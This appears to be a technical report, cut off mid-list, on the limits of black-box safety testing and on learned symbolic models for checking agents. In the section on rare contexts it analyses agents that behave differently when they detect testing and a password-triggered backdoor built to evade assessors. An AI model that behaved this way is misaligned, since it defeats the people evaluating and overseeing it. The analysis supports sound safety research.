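Real homes have a lot in common, and a test in one hallway is informative about other hallways. Wu and colleagues measure this overlap with a number *V*, which they call the χ²-radius. Let *pᵢ*(*z*) be the probability of situation *z* in environment *i*, and let *q* be the single mix of situations from which the assessor draws all the tests. Then

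```
χ²(pᵢ ‖ q)  =  Σ q(z) ( pᵢ(z) / q(z) − 1 )²      (sum over situations z)
V           =  the largest χ²(pᵢ ‖ q) over all environments,
               for the mix q that makes it smallest
tests       ≈  (1 + V) × ln(m / δ) / ε²
```

where δ is the permitted probability that some estimate is off by more than ε. The assessor reuses every test for every environment by weighting the results. If a situation is twice as common in one home as in the mix, its result counts double for that home.

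When the environments share no situations, *V* is *m* − 1, and the formula does not reduce the number of tests. If each home instead draws its situations evenly from half of a common pool, *V* is at most 1, and for 1,000 homes with ε and δ both at 0.05 the formula gives about 7,900 tests, again up to a constant. The reduction is large, but to get the weights right the assessor has to know how common each situation is in each home.

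### Capabilities that work like rules

An assessor may need to know more than how an agent behaves on average, for example that it never deletes a file without a backup or that it obeys a formal rule for every input. Wu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the system, no practical number of black-box tests can certify this kind of claim.

Suppose that 40 true-or-false facts describe each input. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. The assessor may choose any inputs, in any order, and has to estimate the number of failures to within 1,000. To see why this is hopeless, imagine that a fair coin decides between two systems:

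1. One system never fails.
2. The other fails on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs and nowhere else. The position of the block is random.

If the assessor runs *T* tests, the chance that any of them lands in the block is at most *T* × 2,001 / 2⁴⁰. For 137 million tests, this is less than one in four. In the other three quarters of cases, every test succeeds whichever system the assessor has. Any estimate is then wrong for one of the two systems, because 1,000 or less is too low for the second and anything higher is too high for the first. The assessor is therefore wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time.

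Assuming that the system is simple does not solve the problem, because the second system is simple. It only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for Boolean circuits, which compute yes-or-no answers from yes-or-no inputs, and show that a small circuit is enough. They expect similar results for neural networks but do not prove them.

Testing is still useful despite the theorem. The second system fails on about one input in 550 million, so a user who encounters inputs at random will probably never see a failure. The theorem matters when a single failure would be intolerable, or when an attacker can search for the block using knowledge that the assessor lacks.

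Some assumptions do make certification possible. Wu and colleagues use parity functions as an example. A parity function checks a fixed subset of the input facts and reports whether an odd number of them are true. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an assessor knows that the system computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Errors can't be confined to a small block of inputs here, because a system that is wrong anywhere is wrong on half of them.

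### Contexts that are rare in tests

Failures can also be common in use but rare in tests. A developer might test a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region. This example comes from *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* by Vishal Srivastava (2026) of Johns Hopkins University, who is not the Siddharth Srivastava behind PCML. The paper studies systems whose behaviour depends on a context that the assessor can't observe directly. An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it.

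His first theorem compares a safe system with an unsafe one that acts identically except in the hidden context. The assessor draws random tests and estimates the average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the assessor chooses, for at least one of the two systems

```
expected error  ≥  ( p_use × L / 4 ) × ( 1 − p_test )ⁿ
```

- *p_test* is the probability that a random test includes the hidden context.
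- *p_use* is the probability that the context occurs in real use.
- *L* is the difference between the average loss inside the context and outside it.
- *n* is the number of tests.

Suppose that snow appears in one test in a thousand and on half of the owner's trips, and that the unsafe car's loss in snow is 0.8 higher than the safe car's. In real use, its average loss is then 0.4 higher. With 150 tests, the expected error is at least 0.1 × 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.086. With 3,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.005, since the assessor has probably seen snow by then. The bound is therefore large only when a context such as snow is rare relative to the number of tests.

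An assessor who chooses the tests can include snow among them. To rule this out, Vishal Srivastava constructs systems whose hidden contexts are scattered so irregularly that every test has the same small chance of hitting one, whichever tests the assessor chooses. The bound is then (*p_test* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *n* × *p_test*). For *n* = 100 and the other numbers above, the bound is only 0.00018, because the scattered contexts are on average just as rare in use as in testing.

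He needs cryptography to make a context both common in use and practically impossible to find. In his third construction, a kind of password triggers the unsafe behaviour. The deployment environment can produce valid passwords, but an assessor without the secret key would need an infeasible amount of computation to find one. This construction fits deliberate sabotage much better than a natural condition such as snow. The proof also fails if the assessor can compute the function the system uses to check passwords.

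Access to the network's internals could help, because an assessor might detect the context without having to provoke the behaviour. Vishal Srivastava considers a probe that reads the internals and reports whether the context is active. Its quality γ is the share of active cases it detects plus the share of inactive cases it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss to within *t*, with a probability of error of at most η, his theorem requires

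```
18 / ( γ² t² ) × ln( 12 / η )
```

samples from tests and the same number from real use. If the probe is right in 90% of both active and inactive cases, γ is 0.8, and *t* = η = 0.05 gives about 62,000 of each. The formula doesn't include *p_test*, so the rarity of the context in tests no longer matters.

However, the theorem gives the assessor samples from real use as well as a probe, and the black-box assessor had neither. Someone who can collect such samples and score the results can average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that the theorem also relies on, 738 samples would then give the same accuracy without a probe. The theorem therefore isn't good evidence that inside access makes the difference. A probe would be most useful where the assessor can see which situations arise in use but can't tell whether the agent handled them safely.

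### Symbolic models as extra structure

Advocates of symbolic models reply that the impossibility proof for rule-like capabilities allows failures to occur anywhere, whereas a symbolic model restricts where they can occur. If the restriction is correct, a finite number of tests can determine whether there are any failures.

How much a finite number of tests can establish about a symbolic model depends on the kind of model. Suppose an action always has the same result, and works if and only if every fact on some list is true. Once the assessor has found one state in which the action works, 40 more tests are enough to find its full condition among 40 facts. Each test changes one fact in that state and checks whether the action still works. The assessor doesn't have to test all 1.1 trillion possible states, because if any required fact is false, the action fails whatever the other facts are.

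PCML doesn't assume this. It allows any condition, including one that picks out an arbitrary block of states, so the proof by Wu and colleagues applies to it whenever the vocabulary is large. Allowing any condition lets PCML describe erratic agents, but it also prevents PCML from ruling out failures in untested states.

With a small vocabulary, the assessor can test every state. The earlier example, with five facts and ten capabilities, has 320 combinations of state and capability, so 25 runs of each would total 8,000. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one fall in every combination where the probability of a fall is 1% or more, the assessor would need up to 873 runs per combination, or about 279,000 in total. If the assessor could assume that each capability has the same risk of a fall in every state, 528 runs per capability would be enough, or 5,280 in total.

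All of these figures assume that the agent fits the model. At a minimum, the outcome probabilities must be the same every time the agent faces the same abstract state. They won't be if the vocabulary leaves out something that affects the agent's behaviour. Tests can refute this assumption but can't establish it in general, because an agent might break the pattern only in a small set of situations. The assumption is easier to defend for an engineered mechanism, such as a conveyor belt, than for a language-model agent. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, fetched a key from some parts of a grid but not from others, although the layouts were equivalent.

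### Plans that are guaranteed to work

Another response to limited data is to avoid relying on the model where no data support it. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider settings in which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The learner can't experiment and must use only records of successful runs to produce plans that are certain to work.

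Their method assumes the strictest condition and the fewest effects that the records allow:

```
assumed condition  =  every fact that held before the action in all recorded cases
assumed effects    =  every fact that became true in some recorded case
```

In their example, a truck carries a package between three places, A, B and C. In the first recorded run, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The learned model then permits driving from A to B only if the package is at B, because the package was there in the one recorded case. A second run with the package elsewhere removes this requirement. Until then, a planner that uses the model will rule out some valid drives.

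Stern and Juba prove that every plan the model permits will succeed and pass through exactly the predicted states. Since every recorded action succeeded, its true conditions held each time, so the assumed condition includes all of them. The model can miss an effect only if the fact that effect produces already held before the action in every recorded case. That fact is then part of the assumed condition, so it already holds whenever the model permits the action, and leaving out the effect doesn't change the predicted state.

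The model is sound but usually incomplete. It may leave out whole actions, but it includes every possible result of the actions it permits, so it avoids the false assurance of Model A. The proof assumes that each action always has the same effects, so one recorded case shows everything the action does.

With no records, the model permits nothing. Stern and Juba calculate how many runs are enough to make such refusals rare:

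```
( 2 ln d ) × |A| / ε × ( |X| + log₂( 2|A| / δ ) )
```

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of variables that describe a state, and *d* is the most values any variable can have. With probability 1 − δ, the planner will then find a plan for all but a fraction ε of new problems, if those problems come from the same source as the recorded ones. For 30 actions, 20 true-or-false facts, and ε and δ both 0.05, this comes to about 25,000 runs.

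That figure covers the worst case. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) learn one general rule for driving between any two places, so every recorded drive is evidence about all the others. They recovered the true model in each of twelve competition domains from at most two runs. However, these domains were designed to follow such general rules, and the GPT-4.1-mini agent did not follow rules of this kind.

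The strict guarantee is impossible if actions have random effects. Juba and Stern (2022) explain in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* that a recorded case without a particular effect no longer proves that the action can't have it. Their algorithm, SAM+, therefore learns a range for each effect's probability. If an effect has never occurred in *n* relevant attempts, its probability lies between 0 and ln(1/δ)/*n*, with confidence 1 − δ. For 25 attempts and δ = 0.05, the upper end is 0.12. The upper end rises to 0.30 if all the ranges in a model with five facts and ten actions must be right at once with 95% confidence.

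PCML has no such ranges. If it did, its model would show the robot's unseen fall as a risk of up to 12% after 25 attempts. A check with a 1% limit would then reject the plan until the robot had completed about 300 attempts without falling, close to the 299 runs calculated above.

SAM+ assumes that an action affects each fact independently. This is often wrong. For example, when a robot drops a tray, the glass and the plate break together. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) instead assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of facts. The cleaning rule from the start of this report has this form, with three outcomes. The number of runs their algorithm needs grows only polynomially, as long as the number of outcomes per action stays below a fixed limit.

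Other researchers have extended the method to quantities such as fuel. The basic algorithm in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) refuses an action until there are more sufficiently different examples than relevant quantities. An improved version can permit an action after a single example. If some failures are acceptable, the learner can also experiment. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, which learns from both failed and successful actions. Like PCML, NOAM keeps a cautious model for safe plans and an optimistic one for exploration. For actions without random effects, *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) shows that, given enough demonstrations, a sound model and a complete model learned from them converge on the true model.

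A plan that is guaranteed to work can still do harm, such as by delivering a package to the wrong person. When effects aren't random, though, the predicted states are exactly right, so an engineer can check them for harm before the robot starts and the result will hold for the real run. The guarantee covers only plans made with the learned model. It doesn't apply to a black-box agent that follows its own policy, unless a planner decides which tasks the agent gets and in what order.

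### Agents that change after the assessment

Every result so far assumes that the agent stays the same. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) describe a rover that used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After a software update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who still rely on the old model will schedule samples that the rover can't collect.

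Learning the whole model again would be wasteful if only a few entries have changed. The program DAAISy uses the old model and a short record of the updated agent's behaviour to work out which entries may have changed. It then tests only those entries, with queries like those of the agent interrogation algorithm.

New abilities are fairly easy to detect, because the agent does something the old model rules out. Lost abilities are harder to detect, since a record of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. DAAISy therefore requires the agent to take the shortest possible route to each goal. If the old model predicts a shorter route than the one the agent took, the agent has lost some ability. The program compares the two routes step by step and marks the first action that differs as suspect.

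Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning domains, using one record of ten actions in each. The table shows the average number of queries DAAISy made when half of the slots had changed, and the number the agent interrogation algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

| Domain | Slots | From scratch | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
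| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The savings range from 57% to 81%, but the resulting models contain errors. When more than half of the slots had changed, DAAISy got at least 70% of them right in five of the six domains, whereas the agent interrogation algorithm would eventually get all of them right. DAAISy misses a change if the record contains no evidence of it. For example, if the rover collected no rocks during the ten recorded actions, and the old model predicted no shorter route, the outdated battery condition could stay in the model unnoticed. A cautious assessor would mark as unknown every slot that DAAISy hasn't rechecked, though this would reduce the savings.

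The method also requires that actions always have the same effects, that the full state is visible, and that the agent can plan optimally on request. Language-model agents generally don't meet the last requirement. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) drops the requirement that actions always have the same effects, but its agent models its own changing environment. When the agent detects a discrepancy, it flags the parts of its probabilistic model that are no longer accurate and explores to relearn them.

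When outcomes are random, a discrepancy can take many runs to show. Suppose an update raises a robot's risk of falling from 1% to 5% per attempt. The chance of at least one fall in 25 attempts rises from 22% to 72%, so an assessor who repeats the original 25 runs after the update still has a 28% chance of seeing no falls.

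## Whether the model's vocabulary keeps what matters for safety

More runs won't reveal a harm that the model's vocabulary can't express. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase in one attempt out of five, but the predicates cover only the robot's location, its battery and the dirt on the floor. The abstraction function returns the same facts whether or not the vase is broken. The learned model could therefore give the right probability for every outcome it can describe and still leave out the broken vase. An assessor also couldn't use the model to check the specification "the robot breaks nothing", because the specification has to be written in the model's predicates.

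A vocabulary can also include a term for a harm but leave out the facts that make that harm likely. The model then represents situations with very different risks as the same.

### Different situations, same description

Suppose the predicate at(hall, robot) covers two starting positions. From the middle of the hall, the robot always reaches its charger, but from behind the sofa it succeeds only 40% of the time. If 90% of the tests start in the middle, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. In the owner's home, the robot starts in each position half the time, so its real success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. It fails 30% of the time, five times the 6% that the model predicts, and more tests with the same mix of starting positions would only bring the estimate closer to 94%.

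Even when the tests use the right mix of starting positions, the model can be wrong about longer runs. Suppose the owner's robot starts behind the sofa 10% of the time, as in the tests, and tries again from the same place after a failure. The model gives every attempt a 6% chance of failure, so it puts the probability of three failures in a row at 0.06³ ≈ 0.0002. The real probability is 0.1 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.02, a hundred times higher, because a robot that has failed once must be behind the sofa, where each attempt fails 60% of the time.

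PCML is vulnerable to this because each query starts all 25 runs from the same detailed state. If that state is in the middle of the hall, the first step of the query will produce no failures. The convergence theorems assume that such cases don't occur.

Rules that generalise over objects also treat different situations as the same, which is why they predicted poorly in the early version of PCML, though Bramblett and colleagues give no figures. A general rule for fetching a key from a connected quadrant would have averaged over quadrants where the GPT-4.1-mini agent succeeded and others where it failed. Because of the way it broke ties, their LAO* agent always put block A on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on B, even though the rules of the blocks domain treat B and C alike.

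Separate rules for each object and place avoid this error but require more testing. If a robot and a key can each be in any of 100 rooms, there are 10,000 combinations to learn about. Bramblett and colleagues consider distinguishing an agent's preferences among valid plans from real limits on its abilities to be an open problem.

### Where vocabularies come from

The user supplies PCML's abstraction function. Hand-picked predicates are easy to read but cover only what someone thought to include. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn the vocabulary from data.

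*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) derives the model's vocabulary from a robot's skills. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch a key and open a lock, and already has skills for approaching each object, picking up the key and opening the lock. Planning then requires only four true-or-false facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same four facts are enough in a small grid, a large grid, or a real room that the robot perceives through cameras and joint sensors.

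The probabilistic version of the method works roughly as follows:

1. The robot tries its skills in many situations and records whether each skill could start and what state it led to.
2. For each skill, the robot trains a classifier that recognises the states in which the skill can start. This gives the skill's condition.
3. It estimates the distribution of states in which the skill ends. This gives the effects.
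4. To evaluate a plan, it calculates how likely the states after one skill are to satisfy the condition of the next.

Each symbol therefore stands for a set of raw states, or a distribution over them, that matters to some skill. Konidaris and colleagues tested the approach on a robot that had to take a bottle out of a cupboard. The robot learned from its sensor data a symbol for the cupboard door being open, which it needs to predict whether it can pick up the bottle. They also built a symbolic model of a simulated playroom, whose state is described by 33 numbers, that a standard planner could plan with in milliseconds.

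Their earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, shows that symbols for the conditions and effects of actions are necessary and sufficient for planning, but safety can require more. A robot can pick up a bottle and put it down in the same way whether it contains water or bleach, so a vocabulary built only for planning need not distinguish the two. The 2018 method can also predict a plan's expected reward, so a penalty for leaving bleach within a child's reach would force the vocabulary to include the difference, but someone would have to think of that penalty first. Another objection, raised in *Learning Portable Representations*, is that the learned symbols are tied to the current task and don't generalise.

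*From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that invents both predicates and actions from a handful of unlabeled robot trajectories and writes them as a PDDL-style model. Planners could use these models for tasks that had previously required handmade abstractions. The tests were deterministic. Some of the invented concepts go beyond the actions people would naturally think of, which may make them harder to read. If nothing broke in the recorded trajectories, the program has no data from which to invent a predicate for breakage.

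*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) uses a neural network that compresses an image into a string of bits and reconstructs the image from those bits. Each bit becomes a proposition in a PDDL model. The bits have no names, so a reader has to turn them back into images to see what they represent. A network that learns to reproduce images may also fail to encode a small warning light while encoding the pattern of the carpet.

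### Merging only states with the same future

The strongest technical answer to the sofa problem is bisimulation, a rule for deciding which states a model may merge. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, give the standard definition. Two states *s₁* and *s₂* are equivalent if, for every action *a*:

```
P(T | s1, a)  =  P(T | s2, a)     for every group T of equivalent states
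labels(s1)    =  labels(s2)
reward(s1, a) =  reward(s2, a)
```

A label is a named fact that the specification can use, such as "unsafe" or "at the charger". The first condition refers to groups that must themselves meet the definition, so equivalent states also match at every later step. If "at the charger" is a label, the model can't merge the middle of the hall with the space behind the sofa, because the probability of reaching the charger differs between them.

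Few states in a continuous world are exactly equivalent, so Delgrange and colleagues measure how far a merged model is from this ideal. They use a discount factor γ below 1, so that an event after *t* steps counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. Their bound is

```
average difference  ≤  ( L_R + γ L_P ) / ( 1 − γ )
```

where the average is over the states that the policy normally visits. *L_R* is the model's average error in predicting rewards, and *L_P* is its average error in predicting the next abstract state. For the probability of a labelled event, such as a crash, the reward term drops out. With γ = 0.9 and *L_P* = 0.001, for example, the model's discounted crash probability is off by at most 0.009 on average.

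Delgrange and colleagues build a checkable model from a policy that has already learned a task. They run the policy to collect data and train an encoder to turn each state into a string of bits. Some bits are copied from the state's labels, so the encoder never merges a state labelled "unsafe" with one that isn't, and the rest are learned. Alongside the encoder, they learn the transition probabilities between bit strings and a simplified policy that chooses actions from the bit strings. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the original data and in predicting rewards and transitions, as well as differences between the long-run behaviour of the two policies. The simplified policy then replaces the original, so the checked policy is the deployed one, as with the extracted trees in an earlier section.

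The simplified policies generally matched the performance of the originals. Delgrange and colleagues then computed the discounted probability of failure in each learned model. The last column below shows their bound, without the reward term, calculated from the transition errors they report for γ = 0.99.

| Task | Abstract states | Transition error (upper estimate) | Computed probability of failure | Bound on average difference |
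|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 39.6 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0% | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.2% | 64.3 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 7.0% | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 3.5% | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds is informative. Guaranteeing an average difference of at most one percentage point would require a transition error of about 0.0001, roughly 1,300 times smaller than the lunar lander's. The computed probabilities may still be close to the true values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

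Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two particular states that share a bit string. The bound is the average error times (1/ξ(*s₁*) + 1/ξ(*s₂*)), where ξ(*s*) is how often the policy visits state *s*. If the policy visits one of them once in 10,000 steps, the bound is at least 10,000 times the average error. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, where an assessor may need it most.

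Bisimulation doesn't help with harms that nobody has named. If no label or reward depends on the vase, directly or through its effect on something else, a hall with a broken vase and a hall with an intact one are equivalent by definition. Bisimulation also doesn't make the model readable. An algorithm can check a model with 512 bit strings, but apart from the labels, a person can't tell what the bits mean.

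### When the policy or the starting states change

In each of two later papers, Delgrange and others remove the need for a finished policy and examine what happens when the agent leaves the conditions in which it learned its abstraction.

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) learn the policy and the abstract model together. Their agent crosses a building of many rooms while avoiding moving opponents. It learns one policy for each of the four exits from a room, and a planner uses the abstract models to decide which exit to take. The planner changes how often the agent enters a room in each possible state, much as the owner's home changed how often the robot started behind the sofa. They show that, in the worst case, this change makes the model's error during training unrelated to its error in use.

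A guarantee is still possible, with a correction factor, if training covers every state in which the agent may enter a room. The factor is the largest ratio between the two sets of starting probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. A change from 90% and 10% to an even split gives a largest ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With only ten states, the factor could be as high as 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

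The experiments also show a large gap between predicted and observed success. In a building of nine rooms, the predicted discounted success of an agent with three lives was 0.434, more than forty times the observed value of 0.010. With one life, the prediction was 0.138 and the observed value was 0.075. Delgrange and colleagues nevertheless describe the predictions as close to the observations. The agent with three lives did reach its target in about 70% of runs, so much of the error probably concerns how long it took.

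The transition errors in this paper, between 0.48 and 0.78, may overstate the model's inaccuracy because the estimate counts randomness as error. The estimate is 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to the next state that actually occurred. Even a perfect model of the cleaning rule from the start of this report, with outcomes of 50%, 25% and 25%, would get an estimated error of 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625. An estimate that separates randomness from error would be more useful to an assessor.

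*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) shows that an abstraction that is adequate for one policy can be dangerous for the next. Suppose an abstraction makes two situations look the same to the agent, and one of them occurs only 1% of the time. The old policy almost always takes an action that works equally well in both, so merging them does no harm. A new action would gain 2 points in the common situation and lose 200 in the rare one. The agent learns that the new action sometimes gains points, switches to it in both situations, and now averages 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02 points.

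They built a small maze on this principle and trained two agents on images of it. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, merged the two critical cells, so the best it could do was avoid the new action, and it got a return of about 4.8. Their own algorithm, DeepSPI, combines prediction errors with limits on how much the policy can change in one update. It kept the two cells distinct and got a return of about 8.

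The accompanying theorem covers a new policy only if it makes no action more than 1/γ times as likely as before in any state. With γ = 0.99, the limit is an increase of about 1%. A software update that doubles the probability of some action, even in a single state, is not covered. An assessor would therefore have to recheck both the vocabulary and the rules written in it after an update.

### Physical quantities and operating assumptions

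Engineers often know which quantities matter, such as position, speed or angle, and can build them into the vocabulary instead of relying on a network to learn them. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to do this for neural networks that predict camera images. The internal state of such a network usually has no clear relation to physical quantities, so a proof about that state doesn't guarantee anything about the physical world.

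Their principles are:

1. Divide the internal state by physical role. A car's model could have one part for its own motion, one for interactions with other road users, and one for everything else.
2. Make the internal state change when the meaning of the image changes, and only then.
3. Use whatever measurements are available in training, from exact positions to rough ranges, and rely on regularities such as smooth motion where there are none.
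4. Generate each part of the predicted image with a separate, smaller network, so that engineers can verify the parts one at a time.

The second principle addresses merging directly. If *f* is a change to the image and *g* is the corresponding change to the internal state, the encoder should satisfy enc(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(enc(*x*)). When a cart moves right in the image, its encoded position should move by the matching distance. When only the lighting changes, *g* should leave the state unchanged. An encoder that gives the same code to the middle of the hall and the space behind the sofa is "misaligned-invariant", in Peper and colleagues' term, because the code stays the same although the meaning has changed.

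Which changes are meaningful depends on the task. Peper and colleagues give the example of a car whose normal controller can ignore the sky but whose backup controller for bad weather can't. They leave the choice to the engineer, so this approach also depends on the engineer foreseeing what matters.

Peper and colleagues tested the principles separately on cart-pole and lunar lander. The first three principles reduced the error in predicting physical states, although dividing the internal state helped mainly with predictions further ahead. Splitting the image into three parts reduced the lunar lander image generator from 360,773 parameters to 78,101, but increased its error from 0.19 to 0.31. On cart-pole the error rose from 0.029 to 0.052, and in both cases the split generators had received the exact physical state as input. They didn't verify any of the split generators, so the gain in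 verifiability is still a hypothesis.

A vocabulary of physical quantities can still omit the conditions under which the tests were valid. In a University of York post, *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that safety assurance needs models that represent operating assumptions, uncertainty, causal dependencies and limits on acceptable behaviour. In current practice, these often remain outside the model. For example, a self-driving car approved for good visibility has to detect when visibility drops and work out whether it can still drive safely.

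In a symbolic model, an operating assumption could be a predicate such as dry(floor). If every test took place on a dry floor, the learned rules would have dry(floor) in their conditions, and an assessor could treat a wet floor as unknown. Without the predicate, the model would apply the same rules to wet and dry floors. Engineers could add such predicates with little effort for assumptions they already know about, which would improve the model.

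Zou also distinguishes prediction from causation. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assessor needs to know how worse visibility alone changes the risk. If people mostly drive in fog on empty country roads, the records could make fog look safer than it is. An assessor with a simulator can add fog to otherwise identical situations, just as Verma and Srivastava changed the colour of the crates. Zou's post sets out requirements but doesn't offer a way to measure whether a model meets them.

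### Testing a vocabulary

A vocabulary is adequate for a specification if the facts it leaves out do not affect whether the agent meets that specification. Tests cannot prove this for a complicated agent, but an assessor can look for counterexamples in two ways.

To find harms that the vocabulary has no predicate for, people who haven't seen the vocabulary could watch full recordings of the agent's runs and mark everything they consider harmful. The assessor then compares their marks with the abstract states. The vocabulary fails if, for example, a run that broke a vase has the same abstract description as a run that left it intact. Reviewers will miss harms that the recordings don't show, such as a leaked password, so the recordings have to include more than camera images.

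To find harmful merging, the assessor can choose two detailed states that share an abstract description but are otherwise as different as possible, then give the agent the same instruction many times from each. PCML's simulator can already return to earlier detailed states, so this would be a small addition. Ten runs from each position would almost certainly expose the sofa problem, because the chance of ten successes from behind the sofa is 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. If a robot's risk of falling is 5% in one position and 1% in the other, the assessor would need about 280 runs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

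Some of the pairs should reach the same state by different routes, because a language-model agent may act on what it remembers. Others should come from the places where the agent will work, because a simulator's starting states may all be alike. The transition error that Delgrange and colleagues estimate is the nearest existing measure, but it is an average over commonly visited states, so it can be low even when one pair is very bad.

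When a pair fails, the assessor can add a predicate, such as behind(sofa, robot), and learn the model again. Each added predicate increases the number of states to test, so an assessor with a limited budget should start where the difference could change the verdict. If the specification allows the robot to miss its charger in 10% of attempts, the merged model's 6% failure rate would pass, but the 60% failure rate behind the sofa would not.

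## The safety checks a learned model can support

If a learned model is accurate and its vocabulary covers the specification, the safety check is mostly arithmetic. An assessor can run the check by hand for a model with one rule, and a model checker can run it for a model with thousands of states.

### One check by hand

Bramblett and colleagues' room-cleaning rule applies when the robot has the vacuum and is either charged or at the charger. Its possible outcomes are a clean room and a flat battery (probability 0.50), a clean room and the robot at the charger (0.25), and a dirty room and a flat battery (0.25). A specification might require the robot to clean the room within two attempts with a probability of at least 0.9.

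A robot that starts at the charger succeeds on its first attempt with probability 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. A failed attempt drains the battery but changes no other fact, so the robot is still at the charger and the rule still applies. The second attempt also succeeds with probability 0.75, so the probability of success within two attempts is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, and the robot passes the check.

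A robot that starts charged but away from the charger has the same 0.75 chance of cleaning the room on its first attempt. If it fails, it is neither charged nor at the charger, so the rule no longer applies and the overall probability of a clean room stays at 0.75.

Whether this robot fails the check depends on what the assessor knows about a robot with a flat battery away from its charger. If PCML has tested that state and the robot did nothing, the model has a separate rule for it, and 0.75 is a real prediction. If not, the pessimistic model has no rule for that state. The second attempt could then succeed with any probability *x*, so the total probability of success is 0.75 + 0.25*x*, between 0.75 and 1. The robot would pass if *x* were at least 0.6.

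| Start | Clean after one attempt | Clean within two attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 0.75 | 0.9375 | pass |
| Charged, elsewhere; robot does nothing once flat | 0.75 | 0.75 | fail |
| Charged, elsewhere; flat state untested | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | unknown |

A program that assumes nothing happens when no rule applies would report 0.75 in both of the last two cases. This assumption is cautious here because the specification requires a success. If the specification set a limit on harm, the same assumption would give false assurance, so the program must be able to return "unknown".

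### Running the check on every state

A model checker does this calculation for all states at once. Let *vₖ*(*s*) be the probability that the room is clean within *k* attempts from state *s*:

```
v0(s) = 1 if the room is clean in s, otherwise 0
vk(s) = 1 if the room is clean in s,
        otherwise the sum over s' of P(s' | s) × vk-1(s')
```

If the agent can choose among several capabilities, the model checker can take the lowest value over the choices for a desired outcome and the highest for a harm. The result then holds whatever the agent does.

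Engineers write such specifications in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic. In the notation of the model checker PRISM, the cleaning specification is `P>=0.9 [ F<=2 clean ]`, where F stands for "eventually". For language-model agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests states that include the agent's memory and tool-call history, with labels for facts such as whether the agent has exposed personal data or exceeded its budget.

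Some specifications concern order or deadlines, which a single state doesn't reveal. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a traffic rule that a car must start moving within ten seconds when the light is green and nobody is in the way. It adds a small automaton that starts a countdown when these conditions hold, resets it when the car moves, and enters a violation state if the countdown runs out. A model checker can calculate the probability of reaching that state in the combined model. The same construction could express "never delete a file before backing it up".

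The number of states limits this method. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states, but thirty allow more than a billion, before counting the states of any automaton.

### Side effects, plans and counterexamples

An assessor can list a capability's side effects by taking the effects in its rules and removing the objective. For the cleaning robot, this leaves the flat battery and the trip to the charger. If the robot starts charged but away from the charger, it ends up stranded with a flat battery in 0.50 + 0.25 = 75% of attempts. The specification given earlier allowed this in one run in a hundred. If the robot starts at the charger, the rule never leaves it stranded. The success rate is 75% from either starting point, so an assessor who looked only at success would miss the difference.

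A user may also want to know why a particular plan wouldn't work. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, find the reason by learning only the part of a symbolic model that concerns the failure. In their version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. Suppose a user proposes walking left instead. The program proceeds as follows:

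1. It simulates the plan with the agent's own model of the game and finds the first action that fails. A failure can be an impossible action or a breach of a safety constraint.
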